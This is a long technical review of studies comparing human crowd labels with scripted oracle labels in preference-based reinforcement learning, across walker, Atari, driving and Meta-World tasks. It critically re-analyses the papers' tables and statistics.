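In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared a crowd with the oracle teacher on three tasks for the DeepMind Control walker: standing, walking and running. The agents learned with soft actor-critic and the distillation version of REED, a method the same group had developed to learn from fewer labels. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000.

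Fifty crowd participants judged each pair of clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers discarded a pair if that answer was "cannot tell". They sent out 200 pairs per round to be sure of 100 usable ones, and never discarded more than 27.

Ten rounds of 200 pairs, with 50 votes per pair, make 100,000 votes per task, or 100 for each label an agent received. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. At that speed, 100,000 votes would take 83 to 139 hours, while one person could give 1,000 labels in 50 to 83 minutes. In the study, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in all, which is close to the 300,000 planned for the three tasks.

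Voting removes much of the random error in individual answers, but it doesn't remove a preference that most participants share. If 50 people each independently pick the better clip 60% of the time, the majority picks it about 92% of the time. The crowd's labels are therefore probably more consistent than those of a single non-expert, who would be the more likely teacher in practice.

The results average ten runs. Each run received a different random selection of 100 labels from the same pool of up to 200, so any two runs shared about half their labels or more. Having the crowd label clips separately for each run would have taken a million votes per task. The variation between runs shows how much the choice of labels from the pool mattered, but not how much the results would change with a new crowd or new clips.

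### Ahead after the first round, behind after the last

Metcalf and colleagues reported normalised return, which again is the ratio of each agent's return to the true-reward baseline's return at the same point in training. The table's first two columns give this ratio 20,000 steps after the first round of labels. The other columns give its average over the labelling period and its average over the next 310,000 steps.

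| Task | Crowd, first round | Oracle, first round | Crowd, to 190,000 steps | Oracle, to 190,000 steps | Crowd, after 190,000 | Oracle, after 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round of labelling, the crowd's agents performed better than the oracle's on all three tasks. Averaged over the whole labelling period, the two groups performed almost equally. After the last round, the oracle's agents performed better on all three tasks. The gap was by far the largest for standing, where the crowd's agents barely improved once the labels stopped.

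The first-round comparison is the best controlled part of the study, because both teachers labelled the same clips. No agent had yet received any information about the tasks, so the same clips could be used for all three. But the ratios probably exaggerate the crowd's lead, because the baseline agent, which is trained on the true reward, has learned little after 30,000 steps. If it earns 100 of a possible 1,000 points, a lead of 0.18 is 18 points. A low baseline would also explain why both teachers' agents came close to it on running, the hardest task, and later fell to about half of it.

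Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd's early advantage is greater on easier tasks. But the advantage was largest for walking, which they describe as harder than standing.

The uncertainty of the later averages is hard to judge because the published spreads evidently include the agents' improvement over time. For the oracle on standing, the spread is 0.19 during the labelling period, 0.03 afterwards and 0.21 over the whole run. If these numbers described differences between the ten runs' averages, the whole-run figure could not be larger than both of the others.

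If the runs varied as much as in the earlier REED experiments, the 95% interval on a difference between two sets of ten independent runs would again be ±0.19. Only the final gap on standing, 0.35, exceeds that. The shared labels make the true uncertainty greater, but the runs may have varied less late in training, which would reduce it.

### Agreement between the crowd and the oracle

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Random labels would match on about 50%.

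A mismatch can mean that the crowd called a pair equal, rather than that it preferred the clip with less reward. The oracle gave no ties in this round, because two clips almost never have exactly the same total reward, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. If the crowd called 20% of the running pairs equal, for example, the 58% that matched would be 73% of the pairs on which the crowd expressed a preference.

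Metcalf and colleagues cite running as evidence that agents can perform similarly even if their teachers often disagree. This evidence is weak because the baseline could hardly run at that stage, so neither teacher's agents had much chance of falling behind it.

In the second round, matching dropped sharply for standing and running, and less for walking. In the last two rounds, it fell again for walking but rose slightly for standing and running.

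### Agreement within the crowd

To measure how far the participants agreed with each other, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that two participants give the same answer about a pair, and $P_e$ is the probability that they would do so by chance, given how common each answer is overall. Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

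For example, suppose 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second, 15% are "equal" and 5% are "cannot tell". Chance agreement is then about 35%. A kappa of 0.1 means two participants agree 41% of the time. A kappa of 0.45 means they agree 64% of the time, so even in the last round two people would often have given different answers about the same pair.

A second measure scores the votes on a single pair from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. (The printed formula multiplies by $\sqrt{2}-1$ where it should divide, since otherwise no score could exceed 0.17.) Most first-round pairs scored below 0.4, the score for a split of about 80 to 20, so a substantial minority often disagreed with the majority's label.

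Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's labels worked better in the first round because they expressed weaker preferences. The reward model received only the winning answer, so a vote of 26 to 24 counted the same as one of 50 to 0, and the split of the votes can't be the reason. But the reward model did receive the ties, and experiments with B-Pref's Equal teacher had already shown that ties can help.

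An experiment on filtering the labels offers some support for this. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the high-agreement and low-agreement sets shared 27 pairs.

| Pairs used for training | Walk | Stand | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
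| 100 with the most agreement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

High-agreement labels did worse than random ones on standing and walking. They did slightly better on running, but the difference was within the spread between runs. Ties have low agreement scores, so choosing the highest scores removes most ties. It also favours pairs in which one clip is obviously better, and such pairs may teach the reward model little about finer differences. Either effect could explain the result. The test covers only the first round, when agreement was poor, and filtering might work differently in later rounds.

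### Why the crowd's agents fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues argue that the final gap remains because good behaviour is hard to judge, so people can no longer guide an agent as well as the oracle can once it comes close to the target. But in the same paper they take the rise in agreement as a sign that the choice became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

Both claims could be true. A late round might include a walker that strides next to one that has fallen over, and almost everyone would prefer the first. Another pair in the same round might show two decent gaits, which people find hard to rank, though the oracle ranks close pairs as reliably as obvious ones. The obvious pairs would raise the overall agreement, while people's labels on the close pairs would provide little information about how to improve a decent gait.

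This account fits walking and running, where ties and clear preferences were about equally common in the last round. The trend in ties is less certain, because Metcalf and colleagues say in one place that ties decreased steadily towards the end on these two tasks, and in another that they increased after 110,000 steps.

This explanation does not fit the standing task. The crowd ended with the largest gap there, even though people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, ties kept becoming rarer, and their labels matched the oracle's slightly more often at the end. People apparently found these pairs easy to judge, but they may have shared an idea of standing that differs from the benchmark's.

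The suite's reward for standing is the posture part of the walking reward, which depends on the height and angle of the torso. A walker that holds its torso perfectly upright but at 0.86 m instead of 1.2 m, for instance on bent legs, earns 0.61 per step. The crowd's final score was also 0.61, though a mixture of good and failed runs could produce the same average. People who accept bent legs as standing would have no reason to favor a higher torso.

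Sharing clips between runs could also have contributed to the gap. The crowd labelled one pool of clips per round for ten runs, so most runs must have learned largely from labels on other runs' behaviour. The oracle is a program and can label each run's own clips at no cost. If it did so here, part of the gap comes from the choice of clips and would have appeared even with perfect human judgement. Metcalf and colleagues don't specify which clips the oracle's runs used after the first round.

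They already had the data for a test that would distinguish between these explanations. To measure how often the crowd and the oracle agreed, they had computed the oracle's label for every pair the crowd judged in all ten rounds. Agents trained on those pairs with the oracle's labels would differ from the crowd's agents only in who gave the labels. They ran this comparison for the first round, where the crowd's agents performed better, but not for the later ones.

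### The "walk" that was a run

Metcalf and colleagues print frames of an agent that the crowd trained to walk. Both of its feet leave the ground at once, so it is running. They can't tell whether the agent trained to run also lifts both feet at once, and they note that the two gaits may have been swapped.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Metcalf and colleagues took their description of walking from the 2017 study, in which contractors were told that the walker's first priority was to move to the right and that, if two clips were roughly tied, the one with the higher body was better. The description did not require a walking gait or a moderate speed. The benchmark's reward for walking doesn't penalise running either, so the mistake doesn't show in the score of 0.80.

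Like Christiano's contractors, the crowd was also told to consider only the behaviour visible in the video. That instruction directs people towards what happens in the clip and away from what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the wording of the question can change which rule people's answers fit, so a more neutral question might have produced fewer matches with the oracle.

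The score comes from the same function that generated the oracle's labels, so the final gap shows only that the crowd's agents score lower on that function, not that people would like them less. New participants could test this by comparing videos of the final agents without knowing whose labels trained each one, but the study includes no such comparison.

### Whether people would rank the methods differently

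In the abstract of the crowd study, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and test their parts. For that purpose, a method that beats another with the scripted teacher should also beat it with people, even if the scripted teacher and people give different labels or produce agents of different quality. Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning method, so they couldn't test whether this holds.

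Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods using human labels. Their method, SDP, takes 50,000 steps of random behaviour, assigns each the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on them before the first query. The model therefore starts out predicting low reward for random movement. The agent also trains briefly before the first query so that people don't have to judge more random movement.

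Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN and tested them on nine tasks with scripted teachers. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never significantly reduced either.

They then had 16 people train agents with both PEBBLE and SDP on two simple balancing tasks. Seven people taught a pendulum to swing up and stay upright, with 40 labels per agent, and twelve taught a pole on a cart to do the same, with 48. Three people did both tasks. On each task, SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE in either final performance or speed of learning. With the pole on a cart, SDP did about as well with human teachers as with simulated ones.

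This is some evidence that a ranking of methods obtained with a scripted teacher can hold when people give the labels. But SDP is a favourable case, because its advantage comes from training that involves no teacher. A method that gains by extracting more from each label, such as SURF with its pseudo-labels, depends more on label quality. The pendulum and the pole are also much simpler than the quadruped or a Meta-World task.

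The participants also watched examples of success and failure, did a practice round, and read advice on how to compare two poor attempts. One piece of advice was that a pole spinning rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. A scripted teacher that adds up a reward for being upright might prefer the spinning pole, which passes through the upright position on every turn.

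Muslimani and Taylor found no significant effect of the participants' age, gender, education or experience with computer science, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. On the pendulum, SDP agents averaged a final return of 642 when taught by people with a computer science background and 328 when taught by people without one, but even this difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

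Most researchers have not run such a test. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning and found that 22 had used human participants other than the authors. PEBBLE, B-Pref, SURF, RUNE and MRN were among the other 23. The survey is not fully reliable, since it also puts RIME in that group, although five students labelled RIME's backflips.

### How far human judgement departs from written rewards

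Other studies with people in the training loop report very different rates of agreement with a written reward. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts contradicted the true reward in 12.8% of their preferences when they compared two clips at a time, and in 10.8% when they used an interface for comparing groups of clips. Most of these experts already knew about learning from human feedback. In the first round, the crowd disagreed with the oracle two to three times as often, though that figure includes ties.

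Agreement was much lower for drone acrobatics. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that their hand-written reward for flying manoeuvres agreed with human judgement 60.7% of the time. They see this as evidence that such rewards miss what people value in a manoeuvre. Inconsistent human answers would also lower the rate. Researchers could separate the two causes by showing the same person some pairs twice and checking how often the answers change.

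REC, the method in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, extends PrefPPO with an estimate of how uncertain the learned reward is at each step. In a simulator, with 1,000 synthetic labels, REC reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained on the hand-written reward, and PrefPPO reached 55.2%. An earlier version of the paper explains that a human annotator then replaced the program that generated REC's labels, with all other settings unchanged. No PrefPPO agent was trained on human labels, so the ranking of the two methods again rests on synthetic ones.

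The agents trained in the simulator flew a real 220-gram drone, including one that had learned a continuous loop from the annotator's labels, so human labels can be good enough for a demanding physical task. But the labels had low agreement with the written reward, which makes that reward a doubtful measure of how well the human-trained drone flew.

Two further studies collected ratings of single clips or continuous feedback instead of comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns, yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback while watching an agent play, and gave near-identical behaviour very different values at different moments. Some of the disagreement between people and written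 rewards therefore comes from inconsistent feedback, though people may also value things the rewards leave out.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, compared how human and simulated teachers choose between clips and how the resulting agents behave. Their study had 18 users, with different people in different conditions. A study this small can detect only large differences. With nine people in each of two groups, for instance, a difference must be about 1.4 times the standard deviation between people to have an 80% chance of being detected.

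### Researchers as their own teachers

Some researchers still provide the human labels themselves. In Adikari, Peng and colleagues' *LEMUR* (2026), an agent learns from several teachers with different goals. The method fits a separate reward model to each teacher's labels and trains a set of policies that balance those goals in different ways. In the experiment with human labels, the researchers acted as two of the teachers. One preferred a cheetah that runs fast, and the other preferred one that moves calmly and with little effort.

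Each teacher labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in eight sessions, which took less than 30 minutes. An agent trained on only the first teacher's labels took long, bounding strides, while one trained on only the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues describe the policy trained on both sets of labels as a balance between the two. They present these results as pictures, without scores, and say the experiment demonstrates feasibility and does not measure how non-experts behave.

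The scripted experiments in the same paper used 3,900 labels per teacher by default. At the pace of the human sessions, each person would need almost ten hours to give that many. Adikari and colleagues also tested 260 scripted labels, which were enough to produce adequate policies for both goals. They did not run the competing methods with human labels.

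## Uni-RLHF and other comparisons on fixed datasets

In the Apple crowd study, people labelled clips the agents had just produced, so each round of training needed new labels. In *offline* training, researchers collect labels once, on stored recordings of behaviour, and the agent learns from those recordings without acting during training.

One set of human labels can then train any number of agents, and a scripted teacher can label the same recordings for comparison. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of labels on D4RL (the collection of simulated robot recordings), Atari games and SMARTS (a driving simulator), but not on Meta-World.

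The DeepMind Control Suite appears only in two demonstrations, both with its walker and neither with a scripted teacher. In one, annotators compared 4,000 pairs of clips on five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and likeness to a human. The trained walker could then change its speed or height on request. Five people watched three videos of it set to different levels of human likeness, and all five picked out the most human-like one. In the other demonstration, the walker learned consecutive front flips from 200 human labels, using PEBBLE's training procedure.

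### Annotators, instructions and an expert check

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45 to compare pairs of clips, and collected 2,000 labels for each dataset. None of the annotators had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. They could prefer either clip or call the two equal. The walking and maze clips lasted 200 steps, or four seconds, and the others were shorter.

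Annotators received written rules and five worked examples from the researchers for each task. For the walker, they were to prefer the robot that travelled further, unless it was about to fall or walked abnormally, "e.g., walking on one leg". These rules count against the one-legged gait that earned the full DeepMind Control reward.

The researchers also labelled a small set of pairs themselves to check the annotators. They discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold and revised the instructions when they noticed common mistakes. To test this procedure, they labelled 300 clips of a car turning left at a junction. Crowd annotators then worked under three conditions: with the instructions alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Each addition improved agreement with the researchers, which reached 98% with both.

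This figure measures agreement with the researchers, not with the scripted teacher. The filter removes careless answers, but it can also remove answers from people with different priorities. Suppose four of five annotators each match the researchers on 95% of pairs, while the fifth cares more about smooth driving and matches them on 60%. Their overall agreement is 88%. An 80% threshold would exclude the fifth annotator and raise agreement to 95% without anyone changing their answers.

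If the researchers' judgements resemble the benchmark reward, the filter makes human labels look closer to scripted ones than an unfiltered crowd's labels would. They probably do in the driving task. Its rules put reaching the endpoint and avoiding collisions first, then speed, and its reward function gives a bonus for reaching the goal, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. For the walker, the filter may preserve a difference between human and scripted labels, because the researchers wanted a normal gait even if it covered less distance.

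The 98% figure may also not hold for other tasks. The driving rules have a strict order and numerical limits. For example, they allow "equal" only if speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. There is more room to disagree about whether a robot walks "abnormally".

### Results on D4RL

Yuan and colleagues compared crowd and scripted labels on three groups of D4RL datasets. The nine MuJoCo datasets record a walker, a hopper and a cheetah at various skill levels. In the six AntMaze datasets, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. In the nine Adroit datasets, a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

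In each experiment, a reward model learned from the labels and then assigned a reward to every recorded step. An offline algorithm trained the policy on the recordings with these rewards. Such algorithms must guard against overestimating the value of actions that the recordings don't contain, because the data can't correct those errors. IQL estimates values from recorded actions only, CQL lowers its estimates for other actions, and TD3+BC penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions.

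The reward model was either a simple network, similar to PEBBLE's, or a transformer that takes in the preceding steps as well as the current one. The table gives average scores over three runs per dataset. Its "true reward" column is the baseline that Yuan and colleagues call "Oracle".

| Algorithm and tasks | True reward | Scripted, simple | Crowd, simple | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
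|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, MuJoCo | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| IQL, AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IQL, Adroit | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL, MuJoCo | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| CQL, Adroit | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3+BC, MuJoCo | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| TD3+BC, AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
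| TD3+BC, Adroit | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

With IQL and the simple network, the two kinds of label worked about equally well on MuJoCo. Their scores differed by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±3 points around that difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations.

The scripted teacher's larger leads on AntMaze and Adroit each come from a single dataset. On Adroit's expert hammering dataset, agents scored 127.4 with scripted labels and 91.2 ± 62.3 with crowd labels. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce the crowd-label result, so one failed run probably explains almost the whole Adroit gap. It is also unclear what the crowd-label agents learned from, because the published list of crowd labels has no entry for any of the three Adroit expert datasets. On the six Adroit datasets it does list, agents scored 21.1 with crowd labels and 19.3 with scripted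 labels.

On AntMaze, the exception is a large maze where the scores were 49.2 with scripted labels and 22.0 with crowd labels. On the other five datasets, crowd labels average 62.7 and scripted labels 60.8. Leaving out a single dataset can therefore reverse a lead of three or four points. This doesn't show that crowd labels are better, because leaving out an unfavourable dataset after seeing the results biases the comparison towards them.

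### The choice of reward model can reverse the result

The gap on MuJoCo is much larger with TD3+BC. With the simple network, scripted labels gave higher scores than crowd labels on all nine datasets, averaging 74.8 to 51.9. With the transformer, crowd labels had the higher average, 71.8 to 63.3. Two datasets, one for the walker and one for the hopper, account for nearly all of that difference.

Each dataset had only three runs, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. The 95% intervals are roughly ±13 points for the simple network and ±7 for the transformer, both smaller than the gaps. These intervals cover only variation in training, not how the results would change with labels from another crowd.

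Comparisons made with scripted teachers may not hold with crowd labels. A researcher who tested both reward models for TD3+BC with scripted labels would choose the simple one, which scores 11 points higher. With crowd labels, it scores 20 points lower than the other. The ranking of algorithms also changes. With the simple network, TD3+BC is slightly ahead of IQL on scripted labels but 21 points behind on crowd labels.

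Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer captures key events in a clip, which would make it a better match for human judgement. That fits the TD3+BC results, but with IQL on MuJoCo, replacing the simple network with the transformer lowers the average by about four points for both kinds of label. Across the table, crowd labels lead in one of nine comparisons with the simple network and in six of nine with the transformer, but in none of the six with IQL.

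### Repeated numbers in the tables

Several entries in *Uni-RLHF* appear to be copying errors. For the three walker datasets, the true-reward scores of TD3+BC are identical to those of IQL, including their standard deviations. The printed MuJoCo average for TD3+BC is 76.45, but the nine printed scores average 76.05. The printed average was probably computed from the correct scores, and the error is small. It affects only the baseline, not the comparison between crowd and scripted labels.

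Another repeated value does affect that comparison. On one hopper dataset, the same score of 64.42 ± 21.52 appears for TD3+BC with the true reward and for IQL with scripted labels and the transformer. The printed IQL average again differs from the average of its individual scores, here by 0.6 points. If the printed average is right and only this entry is wrong, the correct IQL score was about 59.

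A third repetition undermines half of an experiment on query selection. Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new crowd labels for each of three selection rules and trained agents with IQL and the simple network. One rule picked pairs at random. The other two started with 20 random pairs, then twice added the 40 pairs for which the reward models' predictions were most uncertain. One of these rules measured uncertainty by disagreement and the other by entropy.

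| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 42.8 ± 5.3 | 63.3 ± 8.6 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |
| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 47.0 ± 11.9 | 64.4 ± 6.6 | 62.7 ± 7.5 |

On the hopper, disagreement sampling beat random sampling by more than the 95% interval of about ±16 points, which agrees with B-Pref's result for scripted labels on the quadruped. Entropy sampling also helped on the quadruped but made almost no difference on the hopper. On AntMaze, the figures for random and entropy sampling are identical to scores in the main results for CQL and IQL with all 2,000 crowd labels, so at least two of the three numbers in the AntMaze row are doubtful.

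### Atari and simulated driving

Yuan and colleagues trained a version of CQL on images from five Atari games. They asked annotators to play each game for at least ten minutes before labelling. The table shows game scores over three runs.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
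| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The crowd is ahead in all five games, but clearly so only in Breakout. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the lead is far smaller than the spread between runs, and even the large gap in Q*bert is within the 95% interval.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and the score rises only when a brick breaks. Few or no bricks probably break in many two-second clips, so a scripted teacher would have little basis for choosing between them. A person can still see whether the paddle is about to miss the ball. Annotators were instructed to prefer the clip with the higher score but may have used other clues when the scores were equal.

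The driving experiments measured the percentage of trips that succeeded. The agents learned with IQL from 800 recorded trips by a mediocre driver and 200 by an expert.

| Task | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a straight road | 71 ± 3 | 55 ± 1 | 62 ± 3 |
| Turning left at a junction | 53 ± 3 | 52 ± 3 | 70 ± 3 |
| Coping with cars that cut in | 85 ± 4 | 81 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 |
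| Average | 70 | 63 | 71 |

On the left turn, crowd labels led to more successes than either scripted labels or training directly on the reward. That reward, which Yuan and colleagues had refined several times, combines eight terms, including distance travelled, lane choice and collisions. The crowd followed a simpler rule that put reaching the endpoint first, and this rule is close to the definition of success. The instructions given to the crowd may therefore explain the advantage, as with the ant in the 2017 study.

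Yuan and colleagues also describe the crowd-trained agents as more conservative drivers. In their illustration, a crowd-trained agent waits behind a stopped car at the junction, while the agent trained on the true reward crashes into it. The speed measurements only partly support this description. Crowd-trained agents drove more slowly than true-reward agents on the straight road (12.6 versus 13.7) but slightly faster on the left turn (10.0 versus 9.8).

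### Whether people take a more global view

Yuan and colleagues argue that crowd labels sometimes work better because synthetic labels are short-sighted, while people can evaluate a clip from a global point of view. This resembles the regret account, under which people also give a clip credit for the position it ends in. The Breakout result fits their explanation.

AntMaze should favor crowd labels even more, because the robot receives no reward until it reaches the goal, while annotators were told to compare its distance from the goal. Crowd labels gave higher scores than scripted labels with CQL, but slightly lower ones with IQL for both reward models. Better information about the task should help most algorithms, but the results depend on the algorithm and the reward model, so it can't be the whole explanation.

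The comparisons also don't show whether the crowd's advantage comes from human perception or from the written instructions. A scripted teacher that followed the annotators' rules instead of adding up rewards could test this. If it matched the crowd, the advantage would come from the rules. Otherwise, it would come from something the annotators noticed for themselves.

### Earlier human labels and the Preference Transformer

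The transformer reward model comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*. They question two assumptions behind the usual Bradley-Terry formula: that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. In their version, the probability of preferring the first segment is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t \hat r^2_t}$$

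The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment. The weights in each segment add up to 1, so the model compares segments by their weighted average reward.

In the earlier walker example, segment A has rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and segment B has 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the network gives the first two steps weights of 0.1 each and the last two 0.4 each, the weighted averages are 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B. The model then predicts that B is preferred with probability 0.58, although A has the larger sum. Once the model is trained, the agent learns from $\hat r_t$ without the weights.

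Over eight runs with human labels and IQL, the transformer averaged 49.4 on four AntMaze datasets, while a simple network averaged 20.2. On four datasets for the hopper and the walker, the transformer averaged 83.7 and the simple network 62.4. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the transformer's average was only slightly higher, at 74.7 compared with 72.8.

Yuan and colleagues repeated this comparison with their own crowd labels, also using IQL. On the same AntMaze datasets, the transformer had no advantage, and on one hopper dataset the ranking reversed:

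| Dataset and labels | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Four AntMaze sets, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Four AntMaze sets, Yuan and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, Kim and colleagues | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, Yuan and colleagues | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |

Both groups used human labels, so scripted labels can't explain the reversal. The two sets of labels differ in number, clip length, annotators and instructions, and the implementations may differ too. A ranking from one set of human labels may therefore not hold with another, just as a ranking from scripted labels may not hold with human ones.

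Yuan and colleagues also note that the earlier study found frequent disagreement between human and scripted labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* gives figures for two of its datasets, in which the robot hand turns a pen towards a target angle. The human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs on one dataset and 55% on the other. Random labels would contradict it in about half. With 100 pairs per dataset, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 55% is compatible with random labels and 60% is only barely compatible.

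The paper treats these contradictions as noise and concludes that label quality limits its method's performance on the pen tasks. Yet agents trained on the labels scored 70 and 89. One possible reason is that people judge a clip by whether the pen ends up at the right angle, while the benchmark adds up reward along the way, so some of the contradictions are not errors. Another is that an agent can do well on these recordings without learning much from the labels.

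### Scores that barely depend on the labels

The second possibility is a general problem with offline comparisons. If the recordings already show good behaviour, an algorithm that stays close to them can score well whatever reward it receives. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* calls this the survival instinct and cites it as a reason to prefer DeepMind Control to D4RL.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training IQL with a reward of zero at every step. IQL then favours no recorded action over another, so it imitates them all. On the walker's medium-expert dataset, half of which shows an expert, the agent scored 100.7 without reward and 109.9 with the true reward. In *Uni-RLHF*, IQL scored between 109 and 112 on the same dataset with every kind of label.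 These similar scores provide almost no evidence about whether crowd labels are as good as scripted ones.

The labels can make more difference on other datasets. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset, the score fell from 87.5 with the true reward to 28.0 with no reward. Bad rewards can also lower the score where imitation would work well. When Luu and colleagues reversed the sign of the true reward, the walker's medium-expert score fell to 20.9.

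### Ten labels per dataset

Luu and colleagues more recently compared human and scripted labels on several tasks, including four from Meta-World. Their method, VOTP, uses ten labelled pairs to infer preferences for thousands of unlabelled ones. A network trained on videos of human activities first turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips lie close together. An optimisation called optimal transport then matches the unlabelled clips to the labelled ones in the way that minimises the total distance between them.

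Write $\mu_{ia}$ for the strength of the match between labelled clip $i$ and unlabelled clip $a$. Let $R_{ij}$ be 1 if the teacher preferred clip $j$ to clip $i$, −1 if the teacher preferred $i$, and 0 if there is no preference. The score for an unlabelled pair $(a, b)$ is

$$S(a,b) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\left(\mu_{ia}\mu_{jb} - \mu_{ib}\mu_{ja}\right)$$

Suppose the teacher has labelled only one pair and preferred its second clip. Clip $a$ matches the first labelled clip with strength 0.4 and the second with 0.1, while clip $b$ matches them with strengths 0.1 and 0.4. The score is then 2 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 0.3, and a positive score means that $b$ should be preferred. VOTP divides the score by its maximum, 0.5, to get 0.6, and keeps the new label only if the absolute value of the result exceeds a threshold.

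Luu and colleagues took their human labels for D4RL from Kim and colleagues, and recruited four people with no background in robotics to label the Meta-World data. The table shows averages over five runs, with normalised scores for the first three datasets and success rates in per cent for the other four.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | VOTP, scripted labels | VOTP, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
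| Hopper, medium-expert | 104.5 | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72.6 | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.9 | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 79.2 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 83.2 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 56.0 | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 65.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 81.6 | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two walker datasets account for the whole difference between the averages. On medium-expert, the 17-point gap is well beyond the variation between runs. The agent trained on human labels scored about ten points lower than the one trained with no reward, though that difference is within the 95% interval. The human labels may have led the agent away from good recorded behaviour, or towards a gait that people prefer but that earns less benchmark reward.

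On Meta-World, the average success rate was 67.6% with scripted labels and 67.2% with human ones, the closest match between the two on the robot arm in any of these studies. Agents trained without a reward reached only 51.4%, so imitation alone can't explain this agreement. But VOTP uses only ten pairs per task and generates most of its training labels itself, so the result may not apply to methods that learn from thousands of direct answers.

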